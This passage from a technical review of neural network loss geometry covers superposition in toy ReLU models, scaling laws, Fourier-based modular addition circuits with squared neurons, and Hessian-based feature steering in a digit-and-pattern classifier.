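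Along the way, the output stays correct on every training example, because the interference remains negative and the ReLU removes it. But the function changes on other inputs. When two features are active together, the triangle returns ½ for each, whereas an opposite pair returns 0 for both. Under a linear readout, by contrast, moving along the flat directions changed the training outputs and shifted error from one feature to another.

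At the edge of the region, one of the angles is 90°. Reducing that angle below 90° makes the interference positive, and the error then grows with the square of the cosine. The loss is flat on one side of the edge and curved on the other, so a single curvature can't describe the loss at the edge.

Inputs with two active features remove this freedom. If the angle between the two features is θ, each has an output of 1 + cos θ, and their combined error is 2cos²θ. The sum of cos²θ over the three pairs is 1 at the corners of the region and has its minimum of ¾ at the centre, where all three angles are 120°. The only remaining freedom is to rotate all three hidden directions together.

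The six weights in W now have three different scales of curvature. Under the squared-error loss, which is half the error, the quadratic approximation around the triangle has these eigenvalues for small p:

- about 4p in the three directions that change the lengths of the hidden directions,
- about 3p² in the two directions that change the angles between them,
- 0 in the direction that rotates all of them.

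At p = 0.01 these are 0.04, 0.0003 and 0. Changing an angle raises the loss only slightly, so gradient descent should correct errors in the angles about 130 times more slowly than errors in the lengths. The opposite pair is not a minimum when features are rare. Widening both of its right angles by a small angle e, in radians, lowers the error by about 4p²e², so training would move the network from there towards the triangle.

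These figures ignore inputs with all three features active. At the exact triangle, such inputs put each output at the point where the ReLU switches on, so a small change of angle can recover part of the signal. The best angles therefore differ from 120° by an amount proportional to p. At p = 0.1, the difference is two to four degrees and lowers the error by only 0.3%.

By contrast, rotation leaves the function unchanged on every input, as it does with squared neurons, because the output depends on W only through WᵀW. A hidden layer with D neurons has D(D − 1)/2 independent rotations, or 499,500 for 1,000 neurons.

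Individual neurons therefore have no special meaning here either. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, the rotation symmetry disappeared and many features lined up with neurons. But the extra ReLU did not benefit the network, and if the hidden layer had a bias, training would set it to keep the neurons positive and therefore linear.

### Arrangements in larger networks

With more features, the same trade-off produces various shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with about five neurons on 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the networks kept the most important ones and ignored the rest, as a linear network would. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store extra ones, starting with the less important. The networks first arranged these in opposite pairs, then in other ways.

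"Toy Models of Superposition" measures what fraction of a dimension each feature gets by dividing |wᵢ|⁴ by the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all features j, including i. The result is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others, ½ for a feature in an opposite pair and ⅔ for one in a triangle. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, these fractions clustered at a few values, including ¾ for tetrahedra and ⅖ for pentagons. Opposite pairs were the most stable and appeared over a wide range of sparsity.

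A network can switch abruptly between arrangements of features. Five equally frequent features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. As one feature becomes rarer, the other four move towards it. Below some frequency, the network drops that feature and arranges the rest in two opposite pairs. The loss can also fall suddenly during training as features change places. Elhage and colleagues think some of this geometry is probably specific to their toy model.

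Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, describe these shapes with the frame operator,

F = WWᵀ = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + …

The matrix F has one row and one column per neuron. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the hidden directions concentrate along each eigenvector, not the curvature of the loss. Renumbering the features leaves F unchanged but reorders the rows and columns of the inner-product matrix WᵀW.

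In their example, rock, paper and scissors lie at the corners of a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails lie at opposite ends of a line perpendicular to that plane. The eigenvalue of F is 3/2 in the plane and 2 along the line. When the hidden directions have length 1, each feature's share of a dimension is one divided by the eigenvalue, which is ⅔ for rock, paper and scissors and ½ for heads and tails, as before.

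The eigenvalues also explain the leading error terms in the three-feature example. The triangle has eigenvalues 3/2 and 3/2, while the opposite pair with a separate feature has 2 and 1. The sum of the squared eigenvalues minus the number of features is the total squared overlap between hidden directions. This total is the coefficient of p² in each arrangement's error, and it equals 1.5 for the triangle and 2 for the other arrangement.

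Ivanov and colleagues prove that when a toy network uses its full capacity, each feature must lie within a single eigenspace of F, which is a set of directions with the same eigenvalue. They use this to classify the polygons, tetrahedra and other shapes that earlier work had found. But F alone doesn't determine how well the network performs, because wwᵀ is the same for w and −w. Two features with opposite hidden directions give an eigenvalue of 2, and so do two features that share a direction. A ReLU can separate the opposite features whenever only one is active, but no readout can separate features that share a direction. The best arrangement also depends on which features occur together, and F doesn't contain that information.

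### When interference helps

For independent features, interference is noise, because one feature gives no information about whether another should be active. When features overlap as functions, interference can contribute to the correct output. Suppose two features always have the same value and share a hidden vector of length 1/√2. Each output is then ½x₁ + ½x₂, which equals the features' shared value. Half of it comes from the other feature, so removing the interference would halve the output.

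Elhage and colleagues had already found that their networks treated correlated features differently. When there was enough room, the networks tended to store them along perpendicular directions. With less room, they placed them close together, so that any interference was positive. With even less, they merged each pair into one direction, which represented the sum of the two features and ignored their difference. In one experiment with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, sparse features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, each pair gradually merged.

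In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that this constructive interference is common in realistic data. If the centred feature values span at most D dimensions, a linear readout can recover all of them from D neurons. Feature i contributes |wᵢ|²xᵢ to its own output, and the other features contribute the remaining (1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ.

This solution also needs smaller weights. Its squared lengths add up to D, whereas relying on the ReLU to remove interference requires a length of about 1 for every represented feature, so the total is close to T. Weight decay should therefore favour constructive interference when the features are correlated enough.

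The first test of the idea used 12 artificial features with a circular pattern of correlations, like months that tend to appear alongside their neighbours. With fewer than six neurons, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten neurons, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove interference. With 12 neurons, it could store every feature separately, and the circular pattern disappeared from the weights.

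A more realistic test used passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. Each feature stands for one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding stop words and prepositions, and equals 1 if the word appears in a passage and 0 otherwise. The training set has about 1.6 million passages. In a network with 1,000 neurons, the hidden directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, matching the correlations in the text. A linear readout of the months explained 98% of their variance (R² = 0.98). Words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they often occur with.

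The clearest evidence comes from comparing the network's output for a word in isolation and in context. When "Christmas" was the only active word, its output was about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation passages containing "Christmas", words such as "December" brought the output closer to 1. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an R² above 0.5 in real passages but close to 0 in isolation. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU usually prevented a false positive. The same network therefore uses interference from related words in some passages and suppresses it in others, even for the same output word.

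In a network with 800 neurons, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout could recover 522 words, the most frequent ones, using a threshold of 0.5. Another 4,073 words required a nonlinear readout. As the layer widened, the hidden directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for Roman numerals still had an ordered pattern.

Words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a network with 200 neurons and weaker ones in one with 800. Adding weight decay restored the clusters in the larger network. This fits the argument about weight size, though Prieto and colleagues judged the clusters from two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances. They replicated the clusters in a small transformer and on another text collection, but they don't have a full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

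Clusters also don't prove that a network represents individual words well. Words with an R² below 0.3 still clustered with related words. The network had learned a word's topic and could predict part of its value from the rest of the passage, without storing much about the word itself.

### From some features to all of them

Constructive interference depends on correlations. When features are independent, training determines which ones the network represents at all. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied this selection in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, using the same model with 10,000 equally frequent features. On average, 50 features were active at a time, with values between 0 and 2.

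Narrow networks effectively represented only some of these identical features. Those features had hidden directions of appreciable length, while the rest had directions of almost zero length. As the network widened, it represented more features, until all of them had hidden directions of similar length. The network always represented more features than it had neurons, so superposition occurred whether it represented some or all of the features. The number of represented features per neuron was highest near the transition between these two regimes.

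The reason resembles the choice between dropping a feature and storing it in the three-feature example. If k of T features are active on average, ignoring a feature costs an amount proportional to k/T, the probability that it is active. When the network represents all features, the cost per feature grows roughly as

(k/T)² (T/D) ln(T/k).

The squared factor appears because interference requires active features to coincide. Widening the network reduces the interference, while the cost of ignoring a feature stays the same. The two costs become comparable at a width proportional to

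k ln(T/k).

With 50 active features out of 10,000, this expression equals about 265, and the theory multiplies it by an unspecified constant of order one. Guo and colleagues derived the expression by treating the interference as random noise, and the transition points in trained networks followed the predicted pattern. Well below the transition, doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the loss, and widening the network barely reduces it. Well above the transition, doubling the number of active features almost quadruples the loss, and the loss falls approximately as 1/D.

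With 1,000 neurons, the best linear readout would leave 90% of the variance of 10,000 independent features unexplained, while their formula for wide networks predicts that a ReLU readout would leave about 13%. This is only an estimate, since the formula strictly applies when the width is far above the transition.

Unequal frequencies delay the transition. When the frequency of a feature falls as a power of its rank, networks represent the common features first and give them more room, and the layer must be wider before the rare ones get a hidden direction. The loss is still lower than with equal frequencies. Guo and colleagues kept the features independent throughout, so their transition doesn't include the gain from correlations that Prieto and colleagues found.

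### Loss and model width

The 1/D behaviour suggests an explanation for scaling laws, in which the loss of language models falls as a power of their size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed this explanation in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, before the work on the transition. They trained the toy model with between 10 and 100 neurons on 1,000 features, of which one was active on average. The frequency of each feature was proportional to 1/rankᵅ, so α set how unequal the frequencies were. They controlled superposition with weight decay, including a negative setting that pushed hidden directions towards length 1.

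With little superposition, the loss is the total frequency of the features that the network does not represent. If the network keeps the D most common features and α is above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/D raised to the power α − 1, so the scaling depends entirely on the data. With α = 1.5, quadrupling the width only halves the loss.

In the toy model, with strong superposition and fairly equal feature frequencies, the loss fell as 1/D. The squared inner product of two random unit vectors in D dimensions averages 1/D, so wider layers have proportionally less interference. The trained directions of important features had the same average squared inner product, but their overlaps varied less than those of random vectors would. When frequencies were very unequal, the exponent rose and approached 2(α − 1).

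The later transition result helps explain why this law held at every width they tried. For one active feature out of 1,000, k ln(T/k) is about 7, and their narrowest network had 10 neurons. With equal feature frequencies, most or all of their networks were therefore wide enough to represent every feature. A network below the transition would gain much less from extra width.

Strong weight decay removed superposition in the networks of Liu and colleagues by making them ignore features, but in those of Prieto and colleagues, weight decay encouraged related words to share directions. Both changes reduce the total squared length of the hidden directions. When features are independent, the network can reduce this total only by shrinking or dropping some of them, but when they are correlated, it can shorten their hidden directions and use interference to supply the rest of the output.

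The three-feature example shows the first effect. Dropping a feature reduces the total squared length from 3 to 2. At p = 0.01, with lengths fixed at 1, dropping a feature gives a lower total loss, including the penalty, than the triangle when the penalty is more than about 0.0097 per unit of squared length.

To test the scaling law on real models, Liu and colleagues evaluated four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature, and its row in the model's final weight matrix as its hidden direction. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/D. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to a power of 1/D, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. A similar calculation using published results for the Chinchilla models gave 0.88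 ± 0.06.

Both values are close to the predicted 1, which is encouraging given how little the toy model resembles a language model, but this agreement is weaker evidence for the mechanism. Random directions also have squared overlaps of 1/D, so we can learn little about what training did from the overlaps alone. Language models use cross-entropy rather than squared error, though Liu and colleagues argue that small overlaps affect both in the same way. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so we can't separate the effects of width and depth from the fit. Liu and colleagues expect the losses due to width and depth to be similar in well-designed models, which would preserve the exponent, but they didn't measure them separately.

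Another toy model also predicts a loss of 1/D. In this model, many parts of a network perform the same task with independent noise, which averages out. Liu and colleagues think it applies less well to language models because it assumes that the network has more capacity than it needs. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how changing the width or the feature statistics affects the loss, which would be more informative than checking that the exponent matches.

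## Modular addition with squared neurons

The networks so far received their features as inputs, but in modular addition a network has to build its own. With squared neurons, these features have exact formulas. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. For example, with p = 7, 3 + 5 gives 1. The network receives each number as a list of p inputs, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. It has p outputs, and the target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others.

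Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a two-layer network without biases on this task. Each neuron has an incoming weight u(a) for every value of a, another weight v(b) for every value of b, and an outgoing weight w(c) for every answer c. The output for answer c is the sum over neurons of

w(c) (u(a) + v(b))².

The loss is squared-error loss, and "the error" again leaves out the factor of ½ and sums over outputs.

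With p = 97, the network learned modular addition from about half of the pairs, using gradient descent without weight decay. It fitted the training pairs long before it could answer the others, a delay that *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) studies in ReLU networks. By the end of training, each neuron's weights were close to cosine waves.

### How squaring adds two numbers

Suppose one neuron has the weights

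u(a) = cos(ωa + α), v(b) = cos(ωb + β) and w(c) = cos(ωc + γ),

where ω = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the neuron's frequency. Write A for ωa + α and B for ωb + β. Squaring the sum of the two incoming cosines gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The useful term is cos(A + B), because it depends on a and b only through their sum. Multiplying it by the outgoing weight produces two waves:

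½cos(ω(a + b − c) + α + β − γ) + ½cos(ω(a + b + c) + α + β + γ).

If γ = α + β, the phases cancel in the first wave, leaving ½cos(ω(a + b − c)). This wave peaks when c is the correct answer, even if a + b is p or more, because the cosine repeats every p steps. The other terms of the square produce seven more waves. These and the second wave are unwanted, and the positions of all eight still depend on the phases.

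Gromov cancels the unwanted waves by giving many neurons the same frequency and random phases that satisfy γ = α + β. The useful waves then line up, while the unwanted ones are shifted at random and mostly cancel. With N neurons, the total useful wave grows in proportion to N, and an unwanted one typically grows as √N. The solution therefore becomes exact only at infinite width, and at 100 neurons the unwanted wave in a + b + c is still about a tenth as large as the useful one. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula did, presumably because training can adjust the phases, which are random in the formula.

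With well-chosen phases, six neurons cancel the unwanted waves exactly. Start with one neuron and add a copy in which v and w have the opposite sign. Together they output

w(u + v)² − w(u − v)² = 4wuv.

The squares of u and v are gone, along with all the waves in 2a, in 2b or in c alone. The product wuv still contains unwanted waves in a + b + c and in a − b ± c. Adding three such pairs, with α = β = 0°, 120° and 240°, removes them, because each unwanted wave appears three times, shifted by 120° each time, and the three copies add up to zero. Only 3cos(ω(a + b − c)) remains.

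### Frequencies as orthogonal features

One frequency gives a smooth wave, whereas the target is a single spike. For p = 7 the spike is a sum of a constant and three waves,

1/7 + (2/7)(cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ), with θ = 2π(a + b − c)/7.

The total is 1 at the correct answer, where each cosine is 1, and 0 at any other answer, where the three cosines add up to −½. Three groups of six neurons can therefore compute all the waves.

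The squared neurons can also supply the constant. The squared activations in a group of six add up to the same number for every a and b, so adding an equal amount to all the group's outgoing weights works like an output bias. Some analyses instead remove the constant from the target. For example, *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) subtracts 1/p.

The squared target adds up to 1 over the seven outputs. The constant accounts for 7 × (1/7)² = 1/7 of this, and each wave for 2/7. Waves with different frequencies are orthogonal as functions. Their product already sums to zero over the outputs on every single pair of inputs, so this holds for any choice of training pairs. If the network produces the constant at x₀ times its correct size and the three waves at x₁, x₂ and x₃ times theirs, with no unwanted waves, the error is

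(1/7)(1 − x₀)² + (2/7)[(1 − x₁)² + (1 − x₂)² + (1 − x₃)²].

This is linear regression on orthogonal features. A network that outputs only the constant has an error of 6/7, and each wave it learns lowers the error by 2/7, regardless of the order in which it learns them.

Dropping a frequency raises the error by the same 2/7, and the remaining frequencies can't make up for it because the best size of each wave doesn't depend on the others. In the regression on two noisy copies of the target, by contrast, raising one weight largely made up for losing the other input. So p = 7 has no low-loss single-feature direction, at least if the loss is squared error. For larger p, each frequency matters less. At p = 97 there are 48 frequencies, each holding 2.1% of the squared target, so dropping one raises the error by only 0.021, though that is still a large rise for a network that fits almost perfectly.

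Unlike squared error, accuracy can stay perfect when most frequencies are missing. With the constant and a single frequency, a network for p = 7 outputs 0.43 for the correct answer and at most 0.32 for a wrong one, so it answers every question correctly with an error of 4/7. At p = 97, such a network would in principle also answer every question correctly, but its output for the correct answer would be only 0.00004 higher than for the nearest wrong one, and any leftover interference could reverse their order. An experimenter who deletes frequencies and records only accuracy might therefore conclude that most of them are redundant, even though removing any of them increases the squared error.

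Inside each frequency, much of the weight space is free. Shifting every α in a group of six by one angle and every β by another, and each γ by their sum, leaves the output unchanged. So does turning the three original neurons relative to their three partners in a similar way. Each neuron can also double its incoming weights and divide its outgoing ones by four. That makes at least nine flat directions per frequency, all of which preserve the output on every input. (The rotation symmetry of a plain sum of squares doesn't carry over, because the neurons here have different outgoing weights.)

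By contrast, if all of a group's weights shrink to a fraction t of their original size, its wave shrinks to a fraction t³, and the squared-error loss rises by (1 − t³)²/7. A 10% reduction in the weights removes 27% of the wave and adds 0.010 to the loss.

### Adding and multiplying partial solutions

The group of six combines two simpler arrangements, a pair and a triple. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) turns this into a general method. The method starts from the fact that the squared-error loss, apart from a constant, depends on the weights only through certain sums over neurons. Each neuron contributes to each sum a product of three numbers, which encode the amplitudes and phases of its weights. In a network with one frequency, each sum gives the size of one of the waves above.

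Adding two networks means putting their neurons side by side. Multiplying them means making a new neuron for every combination of one neuron from each network, multiplying their amplitudes and adding their phases. The networks' sums also add when the networks are added and multiply when they are multiplied. The product therefore lacks any wave that either factor cancels, and keeps the useful wave if both factors have it.

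| Wave | Pair | Triple | Pair × triple (six neurons) | Group of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − c (useful) | present | present | present | present |
| a + b + c and a − b ± c | present | cancelled | cancelled | cancelled |
| 2a − c and 2b − c | cancelled | present | cancelled | cancelled |
| 2a + c and 2b + c | cancelled | cancelled | cancelled | cancelled |
| c alone | cancelled | cancelled | cancelled | present |

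The triple here is three neurons with α = β = 0°, 120° and 240°. It cancels every unwanted wave except those in 2a − c and 2b − c, and the pair cancels exactly those. Adding one product of this kind for each frequency gives a full solution with 3(p − 1) neurons for any odd p, or 18 for p = 7. When Tian trained a network with 20 hidden neurons at p = 7, each frequency ended up with six neurons. After he removed the part of the loss that penalises waves in 2a ± c, 2b ± c and similar combinations, each frequency used three, as the table would suggest.

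The same algebra also describes memorisation. For p = 7, the memorising network has 49 neurons, one for each pair of inputs, and each neuron's weights single out one value of a, one value of b and their sum. This network is the product of two networks with seven neurons each. Each neuron carries all three frequencies, so removing a frequency means filtering it out of 49 sets of outgoing weights. Doing so still raises the loss by 2/7, because the increase depends on the function the network computes and not on how the computation is split among neurons.

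Training rarely needs so many neurons, and Tian offers a partial explanation. If one full solution is a smaller full solution multiplied by something else, a path of zero loss connects the two, and the extra neurons' weights shrink to zero along it. Weight decay favours the smaller solution because the total squared weight that n equally strong neurons need for a given wave grows as the cube root of n, so twelve neurons need 26% more than six. Tian leaves open whether such a path leads from the memorising network to the one built from waves.

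To compare trained networks with the construction, he did five runs for each of the moduli 23, 71 and 127, using 512 hidden neurons, 90% of the pairs and a little weight decay. Nearly every frequency had four or six neurons. A search over all orderings of those neurons split about 95% of the groups into two factors, and about 98% of the factors' structure agreed with the theory. He counted a factor as a match if it differed from the prediction by less than roughly 10% of its length.

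The construction matches the solutions that training finds, but the algebra doesn't explain why training finds them. Some valid products never appeared, and phases that could take any value clustered at symmetric ones. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025), which extends the algebra to distributions of weights, also notes that the task may have other global minima.

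### When frequencies share neurons

The last column of the table describes a group with four neurons instead of six. It leaves one unwanted wave, which depends only on c and so adds a fixed offset to each output whatever the inputs are. A network with output biases could subtract these offsets. Without biases, the network can use the same method that supplied the constant. One frequency keeps a group of six neurons, whose squared activations have a fixed total, and small additions to their outgoing weights cancel the offsets from all the other groups. The whole solution then needs 2p neurons, or 14 for p = 7.

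Trained networks did this more often as the modulus grew. Among the groups Tian could factorise, the share with four neurons rose from 47% at p = 23 to 73% at p = 71 and 83% at p = 127. The share made up of one form of the six-neuron group, which can do the cancelling, fell from 11% to 4% and then 2%. That works out to between one and two frequencies per network at every modulus, close to the single frequency the construction requires.

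Deleting neurons from such a network raises the error more than the orthogonality of the waves would suggest. At p = 7, the offset left by a group of four has a squared size of 4/7, twice that of its useful wave. Deleting a group of four removes the wave but leaves the weights that cancelled its offset, so the error rises to 2/7 + 4/7 = 6/7. Deleting the group of six removes its wave, exposes two offsets, and removes the constant, which the groups of four can't supply, so the error is 2/7 + 8/7 + 1/7 = 11/7. A network that outputs zero for everything would have an error of 1. In the first case, retuning the remaining weights could bring the error back to 2/7, since a group of six remains. As with the two noisy inputs, the error before retuning overstates how much information was lost.

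### The order in which the frequencies appear

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) analysed how the same kind of network learns under squared error when its starting weights are small. They describe training as alternating between two stages. Neurons with tiny weights first turn towards the wave that would reduce the remaining error fastest. When the weights of some of these neurons grow large enough to affect the output, the loss drops suddenly, and the rest start turning towards the next wave.

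They replaced the single 1 in each input with a pattern shifted by the input number, and made the target the same pattern shifted by the sum. Some frequencies in the pattern can be stronger than others, and the theory predicts that the network learns the strongest first. For p = 20, they built a pattern from three waves with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. Each drop in the loss should equal the squared coefficient divided by p, which gives 5, then 1.25, then 0.31. Training followed this sequence closely. With the ordinary input, every coefficient is 1, so each drop is 1/p. For p = 7 that is 1/7, half the earlier figure of 2/7 because the loss includes a factor of ½. Learning any of the frequencies then lowers the loss by the same amount, and presumably the starting weights decide which comes first.

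The wait before a drop in the loss can be much longer than in a linear network. In the two-weight network, starting with weights ten times smaller adds a fixed amount to the wait. Here the output is a product of three weights rather than two, so weights near zero grow more slowly, and the same change makes the wait about ten times longer.

Kunin and colleagues prove that six neurons are enough to reach the lowest possible loss for one frequency, which confirms Tian's count and removes the need for Gromov's infinite width. Their argument that the groups then learn independently assumes that each neuron contains only one frequency, which is not true of the networks with cancelling offsets. The analysis also treats a whole group as switching on at once, and no one has yet proved in general that gradient descent follows the two-stage description. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and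 colleagues, 2026) derives a similar separation from the statistics of the training pairs, but only approximately.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found much the same weights with a different loss and activation function. They trained 512 ReLU neurons with cross-entropy on every pair for p = 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, the neurons together covered all 11, and the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly. In their analysis, which uses squared neurons, the frequency that comes to dominate each neuron is one that starts out strong and with its phases nearly aligned.

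Errors don't add up frequency by frequency under cross-entropy, so the 2/7 argument can't explain why those networks use every frequency. One explanation uses the margin, the gap between the correct output and the largest wrong one. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues for squared neurons. If a wide enough network has the largest possible margin for its weight size, each neuron uses one frequency with γ = α + β, and the network as a whole uses them all. For p = 7, a single wave of height 1 gives a margin of 0.38, while three waves of height ⅓ give 1.17. The theorem measures weight size with an unusual norm, as He and colleagues point out, so it doesn't directly cover training with ordinary weight decay.

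## A classifier that can read either a digit or a pattern

In modular addition, each frequency supplies a part of the output that no other frequency can supply. In 2023, Vaintrob and Panickssery built a classification task where either of two features can be enough to give the answer. This task is the main test so far of single-feature directions in a nonlinear network.

One feature is a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 greyscale images. The other is a 6-by-6 grid of random black and white squares, enlarged to the same size and given a random label from 0 to 9. In another account, the same two researchers describe the grids as 4 by 4. Each training image is the pixel-by-pixel average of a digit and a pattern with the same label. A network can learn the shapes of digits, but it has to memorise the patterns because nothing about a pattern indicates its label.

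Vaintrob and Panickssery first trained a convolutional network on mixed images only. It classified about 95% of them correctly. It also classified over 50% of pure digits and over 50% of pure patterns correctly, where guessing would give 10%, so it had learned to use both features. The results below come from a version with extra pretraining on each feature alone, which was accurate on all three kinds of image and made each feature's effect easier to measure. Quick checks suggested that the network trained only on mixed images behaves similarly.

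In this section, "quadratic" means the second-order approximation of the classifier's loss near a minimum. The worked examples use cross-entropy loss. The network's activation functions are smooth, mostly sigmoids, so its second derivatives exist everywhere.

### Keeping one feature and breaking the other

The three kinds of image give three different losses for the same weights, and each loss has its own Hessian. To keep the digits and break the patterns, Vaintrob and Panickssery start with an eigenvector v that has one of the largest curvatures for the pattern loss. They then remove the part of v that lies along the high-curvature directions of the digit loss. If those directions are the rows of a matrix V, each of length 1, the change in the weights is

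Δθ = t (I − VᵀV) v,

where t sets the size of the step. Multiplying v by VᵀV gives the part to remove. Swapping the two losses gives a step that keeps the patterns and breaks the digits.

The curvature of the digit loss along the new direction is at most the largest digit eigenvalue that V leaves out. The pattern loss still rises steeply if most of v remains after the subtraction. If both features depended on the same weight directions, little of v would remain, and the formula could not separate them.

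The formula requires only the top eigenvectors of the Hessian H. *Recipe*, a guide for the PyTorch software library, explains how to find them without forming the full matrix, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Automatic differentiation can directly compute the product Hv, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by H turns it towards the direction of highest curvature. If the curvatures are 2.1 and 0.1, as in the regression on two noisy inputs, each multiplication makes the high-curvature component 21 times larger relative to the other.

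When Vaintrob and Panickssery moved the weights along the digit-preserving direction, the loss on pure digits hardly changed and the loss on pure patterns rose steeply. The loss on mixed images also rose, to about a tenth of the pure-pattern loss by their estimate. The curvature of the mixed-image loss along this direction was within the range of its ten or so largest eigenvalues. They had designed each task to have an effective dimension of roughly 100, meaning that roughly 100 weight directions matter to it. The joint task therefore depends strongly on this direction, so the direction is not a generalisation direction.

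They explain this with a toy calculation. Suppose each feature identifies the class with near certainty on 90% of images and gives no information on the other 10%. With no information, the network assigns equal probability to all ten classes, for a cross-entropy of ln 10, or 2.303. The loss from one feature alone is 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230. If the two features fail independently and the network adds their scores, both fail on only 1% of images and the loss is 0.023, so removing either feature raises the loss tenfold.

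The same assumptions explain the ratio in the steering experiment. As the pattern feature weakens, the loss hardly changes on images with a clear digit. On images where the digit gives no information, the output depends on the pattern alone, so the loss rises as much as it does for pure patterns. Such images make up a tenth of the total, so the joint loss rises about a tenth as much as the pattern loss, for both small and large steps. Once the pattern feature is gone, the pattern loss has risen by 2.07 and the joint loss by 0.207.

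The ratio of one tenth therefore depends on the assumed failure rate. If the digit feature failed on 1% of images, the joint loss would rise a hundredth as much. The loss would barely change along this direction if the digit feature never failed, or if both features failed on the same images. Vaintrob and Panickssery picked the failure rates for illustration, so counting how often both features fail on the same image would test the explanation more directly than matching the ratio.

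### Why the regression gave a different answer

In the regression on two noisy copies of the target, the step to a single-feature solution had a curvature of 0.105, close to the 0.1 of the flattest direction and far below the 2.1 of the steepest. Part of the difference is only in ranking, because the regression has just two eigenvalues and a direction with 5% of the highest curvature ranks near the bottom. In a trained network, where most eigenvalues are close to zero, the same fraction can rank near the top. In the ResNet-50 that Vigna and Bontemps measured, 5% of the largest eigenvalue is about 41, more than the smallest of the eight outlier eigenvalues.

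The single-feature direction in the regression raises w₁ to make up for losing w₂, but the steering formula only removes parts of a direction that damages the unwanted feature, so it adds no such compensation.

We can see the effect in the regression by applying the formula to "pure" inputs, where the other input is zero. The pure loss for x₁ is curved only along the w₁ axis, and the pure loss for x₂ only along the w₂ axis. The step that preserves performance on x₁ but breaks it on x₂ therefore changes only w₂. The joint loss has curvature 1.1 along w₂, ten times higher than along the compensated step.

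Compensation matters less in a classifier than under squared error, where an output at half its proper size is wrong on every example. Suppose the digit and the pattern each add 5 to the score of the correct class, and every other class has a score of zero. Removing the pattern lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9996 to 0.943, which raises the cross-entropy by only 0.06. If the digit is unreadable, removing the pattern raises the cross-entropy by 2.24.

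Strengthening the digit feature could offset some of the increase in loss on the first kind of image, so a step that also strengthens it might have lower curvature than the one Vaintrob and Panickssery measured. But this doesn't help on images where the digit gives no information.

### Sloped canyons

Close to the minimum, the digit-preserving direction doesn't stand out from other directions of high curvature. Farther away, where the quadratic approximation fails, Vaintrob and Panickssery found a separate canyon in the loss for each feature. The loss rises along each canyon away from the minimum, but every point on that path is a local minimum in all the directions perpendicular to it.

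A function of two variables has the same general shape:

L(x, y) = x²y² + 0.1(x² + y²).

The origin represents a network that uses both features. Networks farther along the x axis rely more on the digit, and networks farther along the y axis rely more on the pattern. At a distance of 0.1 from the origin, the loss is 0.00100 on an axis and 0.00103 midway between the axes, so the canyons are barely visible. At a distance of 2, the loss is 0.4 on an axis and 4.4 midway between the axes.

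Vaintrob and Panickssery had expected flat directions like those of the function x²y², which is zero along both axes. Gradient descent on that function stops when it reaches an axis, so a network that had learned one feature would not go on to learn the other. In a sloped canyon, gradient descent continues towards the origin, where the network uses both features.

### Picking the easiest partial solutions

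The slope fits what Vaintrob and Panickssery call the low-hanging fruit prior, a hypothesis about which solutions training finds. They suggest that gradient descent finds a partial solution that lowers the loss easily, keeps it, and then finds the next one. This is greedier than favouring simple solutions, which training should do if those solutions sit in broad valleys.

They compare two circuits (parts of the network that each carry out one computation) that need 10 correct parameters each with a single circuit that needs 15. The two circuits need 20 parameters in total, but training can find each circuit separately. If each parameter had two possible values and training simply tried every combination, finding both circuits would take at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 tries, while finding the single circuit would take at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

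Gradient descent doesn't search at random, so these numbers overstate its preference. Vaintrob and Panickssery also point out that the shape of the loss affects how easy a circuit is to learn. They have no explicit measure of complexity, so their idea doesn't give a precise prediction. In general, they expect networks to learn several solutions at least partly if these are about equally difficult, and to favour many shallow circuits over one deep one. They don't think this limits what networks can do, since later circuits can build on earlier ones.

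The digit-and-pattern network learned both features at similar rates, as predicted. But the two tasks were designed to be about equally complex, so the experiment doesn't show how large a difference in difficulty would make the network ignore one of the features.

The evidence from modular addition is less clear. In small networks trained on this task, circuits for different frequencies formed one after another, but two or three often appeared at nearly the same time. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* treats these groups as a complication because a greedy search would find circuits at random times, so two would be unlikely to appear together.

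But random timing produces close pairs quite often. If five circuits form at independent, uniformly random times during training, there is a 67% chance that at least two form less than 5% of the training time apart. We would need to count close pairs over many runs before treating them as evidence against the greedy picture.

### Separating circuits from the joint loss alone

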